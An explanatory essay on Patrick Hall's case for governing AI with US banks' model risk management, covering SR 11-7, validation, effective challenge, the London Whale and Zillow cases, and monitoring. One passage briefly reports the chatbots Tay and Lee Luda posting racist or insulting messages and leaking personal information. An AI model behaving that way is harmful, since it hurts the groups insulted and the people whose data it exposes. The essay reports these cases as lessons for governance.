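# Patrick Hall's case for governing AI with banks' model risk management

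## Model risk management in banks and Patrick Hall's work on it

Patrick Hall, a data scientist who teaches at George Washington University, argues that organisations using artificial intelligence should govern it much as large US banks govern their predictive models. The banks' practice, called model risk management (MRM), consists of the policies, people and checks a bank uses to find and limit the harm its models can cause. *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, the first chapter of a 2023 O'Reilly book by Hall, James Curtis and Parul Pandey, describes MRM as among the most "battle-tested" frameworks for machine learning, the kind of AI that derives its rules from data.

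From April 2011 to April 2026, the reference text for this practice was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a 21-page document from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Bankers know it by its letter number, SR 11-7. The OCC supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and many state-chartered banks. Hall and his co-authors tell readers to read the document itself and to pay most attention to its guidance on culture and organisation.

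### What a model is and how it does harm

Suppose a bank uses a program to assess loan applicants. The program takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history, applies a formula that the bank's analysts fitted to the records of past borrowers, and estimates a 4 per cent chance of default within a year. The bank lends to anyone below 5 per cent. The Federal Reserve and OCC counted such a program as a model, which they defined as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. The inputs could be an expert's opinions, so long as the output was a number. The definition could cover even spreadsheets that staff had built for themselves, which the agencies singled out as especially prone to error. However, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, distinguished models from tools that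 merely apply fixed rules to known figures.

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. The agencies listed financial loss, poor business decisions and a damaged reputation, which are all harms to the bank. Under this list, rejecting a creditworthy applicant because of a model's error counts only to the extent that it harms the bank. Hall also includes harm to customers and the public.

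A model can do harm because it is wrong. In the loan example, analysts may have fitted the formula to borrowers from boom years, or a programmer may have coded missing incomes as zero. A bank can also misuse a sound model. A score fitted to salaried credit-card customers may work well for them but fail when a manager applies it to small-business loans. Even if the bank changes nothing, a recession can change how customers repay, so that the bank is using the model outside the conditions its developers had in mind.

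Whether a model is wrong depends partly on what it is used for. If a model gives two applicants a 2 and 4 per cent chance of default when the true chances are 4 and 8 per cent, it still ranks them correctly. The error doesn't matter to a bank that only wants to pick the safer applicant, but a bank that uses these figures to set interest rates will undercharge both. The agencies therefore distinguished the ability to rank from the accuracy of a forecast, and expected banks to choose tests that suited the model's use.

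Models can also fail together. If a bank's loan scores, loss forecast and capital plan all use the same credit-bureau data, an error in the data distorts all three. The agencies therefore wanted banks to assess their total model risk as well as the risk of each model.

### What SR 11-7 asked for

Earlier guidance focused on validation, the testing of a model by people who did not build it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC kept validation central and added guidance on how models are developed, used and governed.

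The agencies expected developers to start with a clear statement of the model's purpose, document the theory behind it and its known weaknesses, and show that the data suited the purpose. Developers were also expected to test the model under both ordinary and unusual conditions, including extreme input values. The agencies wanted managers who relied on the output to see how uncertain it was, for instance through a range rather than a single figure. They approved of caution, such as deliberately raising an estimate of losses, but warned against crude versions of it, such as picking an extreme point on a distribution, which gives little protection if the analysts got the distribution wrong.

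Banks normally validated a model before first using it and continued to validate it afterwards, reviewing it at least once a year. This applied to models they had bought as well as those they had built. If validators found serious defects, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under tight limits, until the defects were fixed.

Among other things, validators judge whether a model is conceptually sound by examining its design. They ask why the developers chose these variables and this method, what published research supports the choice, and how an alternative would have performed. They also vary the inputs. If a 1 per cent rise in income moves a loan applicant's estimated chance of default from 4 to 9 per cent, something in the formula is unstable.

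Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. Staff check that the data are still complete and correct, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that the outputs stay reasonably close to a benchmark such as a vendor's score. They also track overrides, cases where a loan officer rejects the model's answer. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently outperform the model, suggest that the model needs rebuilding.

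Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what actually happened. One form of it, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period whose data the developers didn't use. If a bank lends to 1,000 people, each with an estimated 4 per cent chance of default within the year, it should expect 40 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6, so about 19 times out of 20 the count should fall between roughly 28 and 52. If there were 70 defaults, the validators would look for a cause. The formula might lack a variable or combine its variables wrongly, or the independence assumption might have failed, as it does in a recession, when many borrowers get into trouble at once.

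Back-testing is the most direct way to check a model against the facts, but it works only when the model makes a definite prediction and somebody later observes the outcome. Even in lending, this is not always possible. A bank may wait years to learn whether a long mortgage will be repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. For models with long horizons, the agencies recommended using early-warning measures in the meantime to complement back-testing, not replace it.

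Governance was meant to ensure that all this happened reliably. The board of directors was responsible for model risk but delegated the system's operation to senior management, under written policies that the board or its delegates reviewed each year. The bank kept a model inventory, which listed models in use, under development or recently retired, along with their purposes, their limits and the people responsible. Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its limitations were. The agencies expected developers to dislike writing it and advised banks to give them an incentive. Internal auditors checked whether the whole system worked, without repeating the validation. A community bank with a few simple models could do much less.

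### Effective challenge and the three lines of defence

The Federal Reserve and OCC called "effective challenge" a guiding principle for managing model risk, meaning critical review of a model by people with the skill, independence and standing to get it changed. Complaints from a model's users are useful but cannot replace this review, because users seldom object to errors in their own favour. For example, loan officers whose bonuses depend on volume will protest if a score refuses too many applicants but may never notice if it accepts too many.

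The agencies said that effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence. Any two without the third are not enough. A skilled, senior validator whose bonus depends on the lending business has a reason to approve its model. An independent validator who knows little statistics will approve models he or she cannot follow. A junior validator, however able and independent, may write accurate reports that nobody acts on.

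A bank can improve reviewers' incentives by separating them from developers and tying their pay to the quality of their reviews. To be competent, reviewers need technical knowledge and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, rank and support from senior management. The agencies allowed developers to do some of the validation work themselves, provided an independent party reviewed it critically. A record of models that the bank had changed because validators objected was better evidence of influence than an organisation chart, which the agencies did not accept as proof.

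Banks commonly divide this work among three lines of defence. SR 11-7 does not use that phrase and instead divides the roles into ownership, controls and compliance. Banking Exchange, a trade publication, describes the three lines as a practice that emerged from the 2011 guidance, while the OCC treated them as a common way of organising bank risk management in general. In the OCC's account, the first line is the business units that create the risk. They own the model, test it and answer for its use. The second line is independent risk managers, who validate the model and challenge the business units' testing. The third line is internal auditors, who test the validators' work and report to the board on whether the controls function.

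In the loan example, the lending division builds and runs the score, a separate team looks for faults in it, and the auditors check whether that team was qualified, whether it did the work on time and whether anyone acted on the findings. Hall and his co-authors define the first line of defense a little more narrowly, as conscientious developers.

### Where the guidance came from and what force it had

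Hall traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, when losses on mortgage securities far exceeded what many banks' models had indicated. An O'Reilly article on what machine-learning teams can learn from finance also places SR 11-7 in the context of the crisis, and describes its aim as broadening older guidance on validation. The OCC had already issued guidance on validation in 2000. In the text of SR 11-7, the regulators cited the spread of models into more complex products, capital rules that had encouraged modelling, and "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years", but did not mention the crisis.

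Still, SR 11-7 was issued in April 2011, just after the years of the financial crisis, and one passage reads like a lesson from it. It describes validation as an important check in good times, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic and the available data may include no bad years. The crisis probably explains the timing and breadth of SR 11-7, but the concern with unsound models is older.

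SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance, so a bank did not break the law merely by departing from it. The Federal Reserve sent the covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), to the officers in charge of supervision at the regional Reserve Banks, and the guidance was for banks and the supervisors who assessed them. Examiners still worked from it. In its 2021 handbook, the OCC reprinted long passages and added examination procedures and a questionnaire on internal controls. It told examiners to assess whether the people who challenged models had explicit authority and stature, and suggested board minutes as possible evidence of oversight. In Fiddler's *Legal Frontiers of AI with Patrick Hall*, a 2023 interview, Hall described one bank practice in this area as more a tradition than a mandate, but said that regulators "would have a lot of questions for you" if a large bank did without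 it.

That pressure has since eased. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, supervisors will not criticize a bank for non-compliance alone. The guidance also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves). The OCC withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject in a bulletin of the same date, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

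### Hall's career and interests

Hall came to model risk largely through work at software vendors. According to Hall's *Curriculum vitae*, a student project on credit-risk models for M&T Bank in 2011 and 2012 led to four years at the analytics company SAS. From 2016 to 2020, Hall worked at H2O.ai, a machine-learning company, on explainable models, which let people see what produced a given prediction. Lenders have a practical need for these models because US law requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. Hall also led H2O.ai's technical sales of responsible machine learning to US financial firms.

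In 2019 Hall, who is not a lawyer, co-founded BNH.AI, a Washington law firm specialising in the risks of AI. He ran its technical side until 2023, auditing models for clients and helping them prepare for failures. The firm now trades as Luminos.Law, according to his TechTarget contributor biography, *Patrick Hall*.

Patrick Hall is a teaching assistant professor of decision sciences at the GW School of Business and the school's Chief AI Officer, according to his faculty page, *Patrick Hall*, which has entries up to 2026. He also sits on the board of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. His INFORMS speaker biography, also titled *Patrick Hall*, lists him as the database's president.

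Hall also does research in support of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. In a 2024 podcast, The AI Fundamentalists' *Exploring the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (RMF) with Patrick Hall*, he said the framework is "in many ways" based on the banks' practices. Because Hall's own firm supported work on the framework, the resemblance is weak independent evidence that the banks' template suits AI.

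Hall also earns money from the subject. HallResearch.ai, the consultancy Hall founded in 2023, sells audits of machine-learning systems and advice on model governance, and the GW School of Business lists Hall's affiliations with advisory firms in fair lending and AI risk. Hall told Fiddler that BNH.AI started from the idea that AI regulation was coming. Such firms gain when organisations decide they need bank-style controls.

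Hall has described this kind of conflict. On The AI Fundamentalists, Hall praised NIST for having no profit motive and remarked that almost everybody else who offers guidance on responsible AI would also like to sell it. The remark applies to Hall's advice too, which doesn't make the advice wrong but is a reason to look for support beyond Hall's testimony. The article from O'Reilly provides a little. Its writers also concluded that many of SR 11-7's recommendations carry over to companies building machine learning into their products, though O'Reilly is also Hall's publisher.

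## Hall's argument for accountability and independent challenge

Hall thinks AI systems fail mostly because of how organisations are run, and only partly because of how the software works. In the O'Reilly chapter, he and his co-authors describe companies that leave serious testing until just before launch, and others that judge testers by the same measures as developers, so a tester who slows a project down looks like a bad employee. They write that if nobody's job is at stake when a system fails, perhaps nobody in the company really cares whether it works.

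Hall never sets the argument out formally. Pieced together from the chapter and his interviews, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems fail largely because organisations give nobody clear responsibility for them and reward speed.
2. Large banks have had to deal with this problem in their predictive models for decades.
3. The structure that banks built in response works.
4. Other organisations can copy that structure, at least in part.
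5. Therefore, organisations that use AI for serious decisions should copy it.

Hall discusses at length why AI fails and what others could copy, but he gives much less support for the claim that the banks' structure works, which his conclusion depends on.

### One person who answers for the models

Banks put a single executive, often called the chief model risk officer, at the centre of the structure. Hall told Fiddler that at the largest banks this person has a very large staff and budget, earns big bonuses when the models work well, and may lose pay or the job when they don't. The officer reports to the board's risk committee, and the board, rather than the chief executive or chief technology officer, hires and fires the officer. This matters because a technology chief who has promised a new model by the end of the quarter should not rule on objections to it.

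Hall contrasts this officer with most of the "responsible AI" directors he meets at other companies, who have no staff or budget and report to the technology chief. He says this arrangement achieves nothing. This is a consultant's impression, not a survey, but Hall had seen both kinds of company, since he said about half of his firm's clients then came from outside heavily regulated industries.

Kosoff (2021), in *Modernizing Model Risk Management (MRM)*, describes the job of a bank's head of model risk roughly as Hall does. Kosoff lists duties added since 2011 and reports that by 2021 people in the job typically chaired their bank's top committee on models and usually led its work on AI risk. Kosoff held the job at Regions Bank, and so had some reason to make it sound important.

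His slides also show how validators can lose their independence. Validators at Regions coached the developers, and Kosoff wanted reviews that helped the bank deploy models faster. He wrote that at most financial institutions, validators worked alongside developers while a model was still being built. He also hoped to place his staff in jobs elsewhere in the bank. These practices may produce better models, but validators have less reason to find fault with a model if they helped shape it or want to join the team that built it.

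Hall's advice on pay has a similar weakness. SR 11-7 suggested tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews, whereas Hall and his co-authors approvingly describe officers whose pay depends on how well the models perform. An officer paid this way gains from good results, but also when bad ones go unreported. The board therefore needs another source of information, such as the internal auditors or whistleblower channels the chapter also recommends.

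Small companies can't afford a full-time officer, so Hall and his co-authors ask them at least to name a person or group who answers for failures and shares in the rewards of success. They also suggest a regular meeting, perhaps weekly, where colleagues question a system's design and seriously consider alternatives. Star engineers have to face the same questioning as everyone else.

### Blame

"You can't have governance in a blame free culture," Hall said on The AI Fundamentalists in 2024, using Google as his example. He wants developers to sign their documentation so that colleagues know whom to call when something breaks. He also asks his students in an exam who is actually responsible if everyone is responsible, and expects them to answer "no one".

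Many software engineers would disagree. After an outage, their companies hold blameless reviews, in which the people involved reconstruct what they saw and did on the understanding that nobody will punish an honest mistake. The engineer who typed the wrong command knows best why it looked right. An engineer who could lose a bonus for being candid will leave things out, and the company may fix the wrong problem. Blame can also end an inquiry too early. A company that sacks the engineer but keeps the confusing control panel will probably have the same outage again. Similarly, US pilots can report their own errors in confidence and get some protection from penalties.

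Hall's claim is too strong, because an organisation can hold an executive accountable and still let staff report mistakes freely. Airlines must name an executive who answers for safety, and they still encourage crews to report mistakes without fear. An executive can likewise answer to the board for the number and cost of AI failures while engineers speak freely about how each one happened. The two views do clash when managers use signed documents to find culprits. The O'Reilly chapter comes close to this when it says that names on a form leave no mystery about who is slacking. Yet the same chapter treats transport investigators as a model for cataloguing AI failures, and their work depends on people telling them the truth.

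### Incidents instead of ethics

When Hall tries to persuade companies to manage AI risk, he talks about incidents more than ethics. He told Fiddler that large organisations struggle with ideas such as fairness, because sensible people define them differently and the mathematical definitions can be incompatible. But hardly anyone wants to look stupid, hurt people or cost the company money.

Hall's favourite example is Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that insulted various groups and gave out personal information. In 2016, Microsoft had shut down its Tay chatbot 16 hours after release because users had taught it to post racist and obscene messages. Hall thinks Lee Luda's designers might have foreseen the danger if they had looked up Tay.

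Focusing on incidents makes it easier to persuade a board, but it doesn't settle the ethical disagreement. Suppose a hiring model rejects more women than men. Whether that is an incident depends on what counts as fair, which is the question Hall hoped to avoid. Companies also notice some harms much sooner than others. A trading loss shows up in the accounts, while a person wrongly refused a loan by a model may never find out that the refusal was wrong. Companies that care only about incidents will tend to protect themselves first, unless the law makes them pay for harming others.

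### Zillow

Hall and his co-authors illustrate their argument with Zillow, the US property website, which began buying homes to resell in 2018. At first, local estate agents priced each home, staff combined their figure with the estimate from Zillow's algorithm, and another team of experts checked the offer. According to press reports that the O'Reilly chapter cites, Zillow then dropped the experts to make offers faster and told its pricing staff to stop questioning the algorithms. When the algorithm failed to keep up with rising prices in early 2021, Zillow intervened to make its offers more attractive. It was soon buying nearly 10,000 homes a quarter.

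In November 2021 Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by more than $500 million, closed the business and announced about 2,000 job cuts, a quarter of its staff. The chapter calls this a "$30 billion AI incident", counting a fall of over $30 billion in Zillow's stock-market value, although its authors admit that other things contributed to the fall.

They say someone should have asked what it would cost Zillow to overpay by 2 per cent for six months. If an average home cost $350,000, Zillow would have spent about $7 billion on 20,000 homes, and the overpayment would have been $140 million. A challenger could have raised the question without understanding the algorithm, but would have needed enough standing to insist on an answer.

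Zillow removed human checks while taking on more risk, and then lost a great deal of money. The case can't show that bank-style governance would have prevented the loss. Hall and his co-authors say they don't know how Zillow governed its models or what its senior managers knew about the risk. The pandemic had also disrupted the housing market, and Zillow couldn't find enough workers to renovate the homes it had bought. In addition, people decided to make the offers more generous, which is in some tension with the chapter's advice to keep humans in the loop.

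### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading losses are a harder test of Hall's claim that MRM is "battle-tested", because the bank had an independent model validation group and SR 11-7 had been in force since April 2011. Senator Carl Levin, who led an investigation into the losses, described them in a letter to bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

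The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, used contracts called credit derivatives to bet on the creditworthiness of companies. Between January and March 2012, its London traders tripled the face value of these contracts, from about $51 billion to $157 billion. The trades, which became known as the whale trades because of their size, lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

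The office tracked its risk with a measure called value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets. At the 95 per cent level the bank used for daily management, losses should exceed the estimate on about 5 days in 100, or about a dozen times in a year of trading. In mid-2011 the office's head of credit trading asked an analyst for a new model that would produce lower figures. Staff argued that losses had not exceeded the bank's estimate once in the previous year, and by that crude back-test the old model did look too cautious. But a calm year is weak evidence of how a portfolio will behave after it triples in size.

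In January 2012 the office exceeded its own limit and the bank-wide limit for four days in a row. Its staff pushed for quick approval of the new model instead of selling positions. They expected the model to cut the figure by 44 per cent. The bank's Model Review Group approved it although questions remained about how it worked and how the office would run it. The figure fell by half on the model's first day in use, which allowed the traders to buy billions of dollars' worth of further contracts.

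The office ran the model on spreadsheets, and staff typed in the trading data by hand. Both the typing and the formulas introduced errors. JPMorgan's own task force found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates when the analyst had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake halved the movements the model measured and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. In May the bank went back to the old model, and the office's figure nearly doubled.

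In late February, a different model had estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year under severe stress, which was very close to the eventual loss. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage".

The OCC examined the bank afterwards and found that the Model Review Group lacked stature and could not provide effective challenge. JPMorgan was using 40 value-at-risk models that the group had rejected. The investment office had also used another model for several years without the required approval, because its developers had not handed over the documents the reviewers wanted. The reviewers never raised this with senior management. According to the bank's task force, some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders.

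A defender of MRM can fairly reply that JPMorgan practised it in form but not in substance. SR 11-7 made influence one of the conditions for effective challenge, and the reviewers plainly had too little. JPMorgan also started using the new model only nine months after the guidance came out, which is not long to change a large bank. But if every failure proves only that a bank wasn't really practising MRM, no failure can count against MRM, and "battle-tested" means little more than "in use for a long time".

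A comparison of losses at banks with strong and weak validators would be better evidence. Hall and his co-authors do not cite one, and it would be hard to produce. A loss that a validator prevents never appears in the accounts, and SR 11-7 applied to all the large US banks at once, which leaves no obvious group to compare them with. The London Whale supports Hall's view that people and incentives cause much of the harm from models, but it also gives reason to doubt that an independent review group will reliably prevent it.

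Levin instead concluded from the affair that regulators should limit banks' freedom to design their own models and make banks hold more capital, so that they could survive when staff ignored warnings. JPMorgan had enough capital to absorb the loss. An organisation that copies only a bank's model governance lacks that second protection. In many settings money would be little help anyway, for example to a patient whom a hospital wrongly sent home because of a model's error.

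### Others who took the idea from banks

Others had recommended the banks' methods for machine learning before Hall. In 2018 the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, and the data company Immuta published *Beyond Explainability*. According to a summary by Altiorem, an online library of research on sustainable finance, the report advised organisations to set up three lines of defence for machine learning and to base the depth of each review on factors such as the model's effect on individual rights and how well people could explain its results. Andrew Burt, who co-wrote the report, later founded BNH.AI with Hall.

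In a 2019 O'Reilly article on lessons from finance, Lorica, Doddi and Talby went through SR 11-7 topic by topic and matched its roles to those in a technology company. Data scientists and engineers would own the models, and a separate team of similar specialists would validate them. The three writers found little in the guidance surprising and valued it mainly for bringing the important points together. However, the combined risk of running several models at once seemed new to machine-learning teams, many of which had not begun to think about it.

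So the idea had some currency before Hall's book, though partly within his own professional circle.

Hall said the NIST AI RMF is "in many ways" based on MRM when explaining on The AI Fundamentalists why a large US bank would need to change little to follow it. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) groups the two together as voluntary guidance focused on how organisations govern their models, and both recommend validation and documentation.

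Similar advice can come from different sources, though. Testing and record-keeping are common to many kinds of risk management, and NIST had already published frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy that sort their advice into broad functions, as the AI framework does. The AI framework also covers privacy, safety and bias, while SR 11-7 was mostly about harm to the bank. Hall is well placed to know what influenced the text, because he has sat on the calls where NIST's staff and researchers work through public comments, but the claim that it came from MRM still rests on his word.

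### Who enforces it

Keeping the structure up is harder than copying it. Hall told Fiddler that market pressure to release products quickly is the main obstacle to responsible AI, and that regulation is the main thing that overcomes it. He said working in consumer finance is a different world from working at a big unregulated technology company. In *Keeping Science in Data Science with Patrick Hall*, an episode of the Pondering AI podcast from about 2022, he said that mostly the largest organisations had begun to manage the risks of machine learning, along with some smaller ones whose systems could do serious harm. Companies that would spend years testing other important software let their data scientists release models as fast as they could.

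NIST can't change this because its framework is voluntary. Hall thinks the pressure will have to come from agencies that can punish companies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2023 he also expected a lot from the EU's AI Act and from local laws such as New York City's, which requires bias audits of hiring tools.

O'Shaughnessy gives another reason the banks' methods may not work well in other industries. Flexible guidance might work in finance because regulators and major banks share some interests, such as avoiding misused models and financial crises. He expects such guidance to work less well where an industry and its regulators want different things. The London Whale case suggests that even in banking, people lower in a firm can lack this shared interest. JPMorgan as a whole had good reason to want an accurate measure of its risk, but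 its investment office wanted a lower one. A social media company whose recommendation model holds users' attention by upsetting them may not want an accurate measure of the harm at any level of the company, and no bank examiner will require one.

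## The controls Hall takes from banking and how they work

A company that doesn't answer to bank examiners has to decide for itself which controls are worth the money. In the O'Reilly chapter, Hall and his co-authors give a long list of controls, much of it from MRM, and tell readers to pick what suits their organisation. What each control does is illustrated below with an invented lender that makes personal loans online. Its credit model sorts applicants into low, middle and high risk bands by their estimated chance of default.

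### Risk tiering

A lender's validators have limited time, so Hall and his co-authors rank models by materiality, which they define as the probability of a harm multiplied by the likely loss. Models with high materiality get the most human attention, and those with low materiality get little.

Suppose the lender has three models. Its credit model has a 2 per cent chance each year of an error that would cost $50 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. Its marketing model, used to select who receives a mailing, has a 20 per cent chance each year of wasting $100,000, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. The treasury uses the third model to decide how much cash to hold. That model has only a 0.1 per cent chance each year of failing badly, but the failure would cost $2 billion, so the expected loss is $2 million a year. The treasury model therefore gets the most scrutiny.

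But nobody at the lender knows whether the 0.1 per cent figure is right. Staff can use past campaigns to estimate how often mailings go wrong, but the treasury model has never failed, so they have no failures to count. If the true chance is 0.01 per cent, the expected loss is $200,000, and the credit model should come first. If it is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $20 million. Waiting for more data helps very little, because ten years without a failure would be consistent with all of these estimates. Even at 1 per cent a year, the lender would have a 90 per cent chance of that.

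Hall and his co-authors use a US legal test for negligence as their guide. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* explains that, in a 1947 case about a barge that sank, the court multiplied the probability of an accident by the injury it would cause and compared the result with the cost of precautions. Materiality leaves out the cost of precautions, but the lender needs to consider it. Spending $30,000 a year on validating the marketing model can't pay off, even if it removes all the risk, while spending the same amount on the credit model pays off if it cuts the risk by 3 per cent.

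Using broad levels instead of figures doesn't solve the problem. In *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, Hall and Atherton (2024) adapt a matrix from NIST's computer-security guidance. Staff rate likelihood and impact on five levels each, then use the matrix to find one of five tiers, with Tier 1 the most serious. If the lender used this matrix, the credit and treasury models would both get the lowest likelihood rating, which covers anything that happens less than once in ten years, and both would be in Tier 4. The marketing model would be in Tier 4 too if the lender counted $100,000 as a minor loss, so all three models would get the same tier even though their expected losses differ by up to a hundred times.

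Hall and Atherton offer the matrix only as an example to adapt, and they say a method for estimating monetary losses from test results is among the things still missing. SR 26-2 instead bases materiality on exposure and purpose, according to the *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* by the consultancy Management Solutions.

Tiering becomes a formality when the lending division chooses whatever probability lets its model avoid a review. The lender can make this harder by having validators approve each tier and by recording the range of plausible probabilities, not just one figure. It should also closely review any model whose failure could ruin the lender, however unlikely that failure seems.

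### Documentation and the inventory

The credit model's developers record their work in a standard template, ideally as they go. Hall and his co-authors combine headings that banks typically use with those in the annexes to the EU's AI Act:

- Basic information, such as the developers' names, the intended uses and the potential harms.
- Development data, including its sources, the meaning of each field and any effects on privacy.
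- The model itself, with its training method, specification and performance.
- Testing for quality, discrimination and security, and what the developers did about the problems they found.
- Deployment, including plans for monitoring, appeals, audits, changes and incidents.
- References to peer-reviewed research.

The document for a high-risk model can run to hundreds of pages. If, for example, a developer coded missing incomes as zero and has since left the company, a validator can still find that choice in the data section and question it. A blank testing section suggests that somebody skipped the tests.

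A completed section in a model's documentation doesn't prove that anyone did the tests well. Developers in a hurry can copy paragraphs from the last model's document, or choose a method first and write the justification later. Asking a colleague to rebuild the model from the document alone is a better check than counting blank sections.

The inventory covers all the lender's models. Hall and his co-authors say that an organisation should know how many machine-learning systems it has in use, how many customers or users they affect, and who is accountable for each. Each entry should also link to the model's monitoring results, audits, planned changes and incident plan. If a credit bureau changes the format of its data, the lender can look up which models use that data and whom to call.

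Keeping a complete inventory gets harder as the number of models grows. In the course slides *Model Risk Governance*, Osterrieder (2025) puts a large bank's inventory at 2,000 to 5,000 models and says many institutions are still discovering unregistered ones in spreadsheets. An inventory that relies on owners to register their models will tend to miss those whose owners want to avoid review. Nobody will validate or monitor the missing models, so the lender should check the list against other records, such as software purchases.

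### Validation and process audit

Hall and his co-authors describe two reviews before a model's release. The first is technical validation, in which validators look for faults and work with the developers to fix them. For example, the credit model might use the number of calls each person has received from the collections department. The lender calls only borrowers who have fallen behind, so this variable predicts default very well in the historical data, but it is always zero for new applicants. The developers see excellent test results, but a validator who asks when each piece of data becomes available will spot the problem. The validator lists such faults in a report and specifies which ones the developers must fix before release.

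Audit and compliance staff then review the process, checking the design, documents and deployment plans against the law and the lender's own rules. They record each gap they find. For example, the lender may have no way to give refused applicants the reasons that US law requires, or a developer may have marked a validator's objection as resolved without changing anything. Both reviews happen again after a major update or at agreed intervals.

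Validation is worth little if validators rerun the developers' tests on the developers' data, because they will get the same results. Auditors who check only that a validation report exists won't notice this. Outside auditors may not be better. Hall and his co-authors warn that professional standards for AI auditors barely existed in 2023, and that without them an audit can become a "tech-washing" exercise that certifies a harmful system.

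### Monitoring

After release, staff watch for changes in the data going into the model and in the scores coming out. Hall and his co-authors also suggest monitoring accuracy, fairness, unusual inputs and signs of attack. The lender can't measure accuracy until it learns who defaults, but it can check whether today's applicants resemble the people in the data used to develop the model.

Banks often do this with the population stability index, which is not Hall's own measure. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call it the most widely used measure of its kind. For each score band, an analyst subtracts the expected share of applicants from the actual share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm (ln) of actual divided by expected. The index is the sum over all bands:

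PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

Suppose the developers expected 50 per cent of applicants in the low-risk band, 30 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent in the high-risk band, but this month's shares are 30, 30 and 40 per cent.

| Risk band | Expected | Actual | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.50) | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(1) | 0 |
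| High | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20) | 0.14 |
| Total | | | | 0.24 |

When a band shrinks, both the difference and the logarithm are negative, so their product is positive. Losses in one band therefore can't cancel out gains in another.

The usual thresholds come from a 1994 book by Lewis on credit scoring. According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Lewis advised no action below 0.10, some investigation between 0.10 and 0.25, and possibly a new model above 0.25. By that standard, the lender should investigate. But Minitab, a statistical software company, classes 0.2 as a severe difference in its guide *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*. Practitioners and researchers have long admitted that Lewis's cut-offs are arbitrary.

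The thresholds also don't account for the number of applicants. A branch with ten applicants, of whom 3, 3 and 4 fall into the three bands, gets the same 0.24 as a lender with 10,000, although with ten people the shift could easily be due to chance. Standard significance tests, by contrast, can flag trivial changes when the sample is large. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose share of men rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, but few lenders would care about so small a change.

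Even a reliable index measures only how much the mix of applicants has changed, not whether the model's predictions are accurate. Suppose people in the three bands default at rates of 1, 4 and 10 per cent, just as the model predicts. The new mix raises the average default rate from 3.7 to 5.5 per cent, which matters for the lender's profits, but the model is still correct. If instead a recession doubles the default rate in every band while the mix stays the same, the index is zero even though the model predicts only half the defaults that occur. The lender therefore still needs outcomes analysis once it knows who defaulted.

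A change in the index can also come from how the lender collects its data. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing. A model that treats frequent credit checks as a warning sign then rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

In the invented case, staff find that the latest version of the lender's phone app collects monthly income, but the model is built for annual income. The model treats an applicant who earns $5,000 a month as if they earned $5,000 a year, so the lender has been refusing good borrowers.

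They find this only because someone was required to look. Monitoring becomes paperwork when an analyst files the same amber warning every month and no one has to act on it. The lender should decide in advance who investigates when each threshold is crossed, by when, and who can suspend the model.

### Change management

The app's designers probably did not know that the credit model used the income field. Hall and his co-authors recommend change management because a change in one part of a system can have side effects elsewhere, including in software from other companies.

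At the lender, the app team would submit the new form before releasing it. The inventory would show that the credit model depends on the form, and the model's owner would run some test applications through both. Validators would decide whether the change was large enough to need a new review. The lender would log each version, what changed and who approved it, so that staff could look up recent changes if refusals jumped.

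Requiring review only for major changes is the weak point, because teams under pressure will call their changes minor, and a renamed box on a form does look minor. The lender could instead require a test whenever a change affects data that a high-risk model uses.

### What Hall adds to the banks' practice

Hall's main reason for going beyond MRM comes from SR 11-7, in which the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that model risk "cannot be eliminated", even with good modelling and validation. Hall and his co-authors conclude that incidents will eventually happen. This doesn't strictly follow for a single model, which a bank might retire before anything goes wrong, but a large organisation is nearly certain to have an incident eventually. If a bank has 100 models, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure is 87 per cent.

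Hall wants organisations to write and rehearse an incident response plan before they release a system. The idea comes from computer security, where plans mostly deal with attackers. In *What to do when AI fails* (O'Reilly, 2020), Hall and Andrew Burt point out that AI can cause an incident without an attacker, simply by making wrong predictions. Their law firm, BNH.AI, published checklists for six phases of incident response the same year.

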